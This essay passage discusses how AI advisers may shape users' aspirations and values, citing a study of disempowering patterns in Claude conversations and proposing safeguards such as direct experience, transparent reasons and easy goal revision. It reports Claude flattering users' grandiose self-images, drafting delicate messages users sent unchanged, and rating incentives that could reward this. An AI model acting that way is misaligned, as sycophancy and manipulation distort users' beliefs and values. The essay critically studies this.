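The best available estimate comes from *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's 2026 study of disempowering patterns in real conversations. The researchers analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using automated methods designed to protect users' privacy. A language model rated how likely each conversation was to leave a user with a distorted view of reality, lead her to value judgments that were not authentically hers, or lead her to act against her values.

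The model detected a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations, of inauthentic value judgments in about one in 2,100, and of actions against the user's values in about one in 6,000. Milder risks were much more common, and rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and lifestyle. Even at the low rate of one in 2,100, a service with ten million conversations a day would have nearly 5,000 with a severe risk of inauthentic value judgments.

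Some of the patterns resemble the cases of the guard and Brooks. In some conversations, Claude emphatically endorsed users' grandiose ideas about who they were. In others, it wrote complete personal messages on delicate matters that users seemed to send unchanged. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with a greater risk of disempowerment, so a company that trained its models to earn high ratings could unintentionally increase that risk.

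The study measured the potential for harm, so it can't show how many people's values changed. It also covered only one company's assistant. For aspirants, the biggest limitation may be that the researchers rated conversations one at a time. The parent's idea of patience could change over a hundred pleasant conversations, none of which would look alarming by itself.

### Whether teachers and advertisers are any different

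One might reply that people have always gotten their aspirations from others. Lang points out that advertisers, political campaigns, friends and family constantly nudge people, and that some of these influences are probably much too strong. Brown describes people as "recommended selves", because they choose careers, homes and partners partly on others' advice, and those choices help make them who they are. The listener wants to love quartets only because she once sat beside a friend who did.

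This reply shows that influence alone can't be the objection, since no helper could teach her anything without influencing her. Lang adds that a personalized adviser has some advantages over an advertiser, because the user chooses it, oversees it and supplies the values it works from. An AI may also have less reason to push its own taste than a music teacher who has spent thirty years defending Bartók, and it could introduce the listener to composers her friend has never heard of.

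But an aspirant can usually judge where a person's advice comes from. The listener knows that her friend loves Bartók and is a little snobbish about Haydn, so she can allow for those tastes. She may also hear other people at the concert disagree with her friend. She has no comparable way to know which recordings or opinions shaped an AI's idea of a music lover. She also can't easily find out that it has told thousands of other beginners the same thing.

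Advertisers are a poor standard for AI. A concert hall that shames a listener about her taste to sell tickets doesn't excuse an app that does the same. Ammann's criteria for legitimate value change apply to both, and an AI could meet them as well as a good teacher does or fail them as badly as the worst advertisement.

### Keeping the aspiration her own

The simplest protection is direct contact with the thing a person hopes to value. When the app tells the listener that a slow movement is serene, she can play it and hear whether it is. The parent can watch his daughter tie a lace. The guard could have read his poems aloud to other people who wrote poetry, and some of them would have looked bored at the weaker lines. Lang expects many personalized advisers to send users to explore things outside the conversation. An adviser for someone who wanted to be a more attentive father should not end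 up reducing his time with his family.

Listening to a piece is less effective if the AI has already told the listener what she will find. Someone who expects serenity may hear it in a movement that is closer to a quarrel. The listener could play the piece before reading about it and write down a sentence of her own. The parent could likewise describe his wish in his own words before asking a coach to improve them. Even if their descriptions are clumsy, both people will have something to compare with the AI's.

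It also helps to know several people who hold the value in different ways. If the listener's friend loves quartets for their arguments, her teacher for their construction and an amateur cellist for the pleasure of playing with three other people, the listener will be less likely to mistake any one version for the whole. An AI could describe all three, but it can't show her what each puts up with for the music. A second AI may be better than nothing, as it was for Brooks, but two systems trained on similar material may share a narrow picture of the value.

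The people who most need human role models have the hardest time finding them. Telling a man on twelve-hour shifts to consult several poets would have been little use. Ji argues that AI systems should take account of such differences in circumstances, and should not assume that everyone can find other advice or recover equally well from a mistake. To serve this man well, a chatbot might have found him a local writing group that met after his shift, or a magazine that replied to its contributors.

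Seeing the reasons for a recommendation would help an aspirant argue with it. Brown's example is a mother who asks her proud son how he would feel, as an oncologist, about giving patients bad news several times a month. He can see what worries her and can tell her if she is wrong about him. The app could show the listener that it is suggesting Haydn because she finished the last three Haydn quartets, and she might reply that she finished them because they were short. Brown concludes that people need recommenders they can understand and control.

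Ji goes further and proposes "existential honesty", which means a system should say what it has assumed about success or a good life, what it can't know, and which alternatives its advice makes harder to see. The coach might say that it has taken patience to mean staying calm, that other people mean something else by it, and that it can't tell which meaning will matter to him in a year.

Still, such statements may have limited effect. Language models' explanations don't always match the real basis of their answers, and in Williams-Ceci's experiments people's attitudes shifted even when researchers warned them about the bias. A disclaimer under every answer would probably work no better. It seems wiser to limit what the system says about the aspirant's character and goals than to rely on her to discount it.

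Finally, the aspirant should be able to revise the goal easily. The coach could keep the parent's original sentence beside the current version of his goal and mark which phrases it had suggested. Every few months it could show him both and ask him to write the goal again without a draft from the coach. The listener could switch off her discovery score, or have it expire after the first month. An edit button is not enough, because someone who has adopted the AI's version of their goal may never feel the need to press it.

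Editing cannot undo some consequences. Ji therefore proposes "counterfactual reparation", which would require companies and institutions to keep records of the assumptions behind their advice, take responsibility when that advice is overconfident, and help people return to paths they gave up because of it. Courts may offer less. Sixth Tone reports that in January 2026 a Chinese court dismissed what many described as the country's first lawsuit over an AI hallucination. The court ruled that developers are not automatically liable and that users must prove fault and damages. The guard could perhaps have proved the price of his train ticket to Hangzhou, but it would be much harder to value the months he spent writing for a contract that did not exist.
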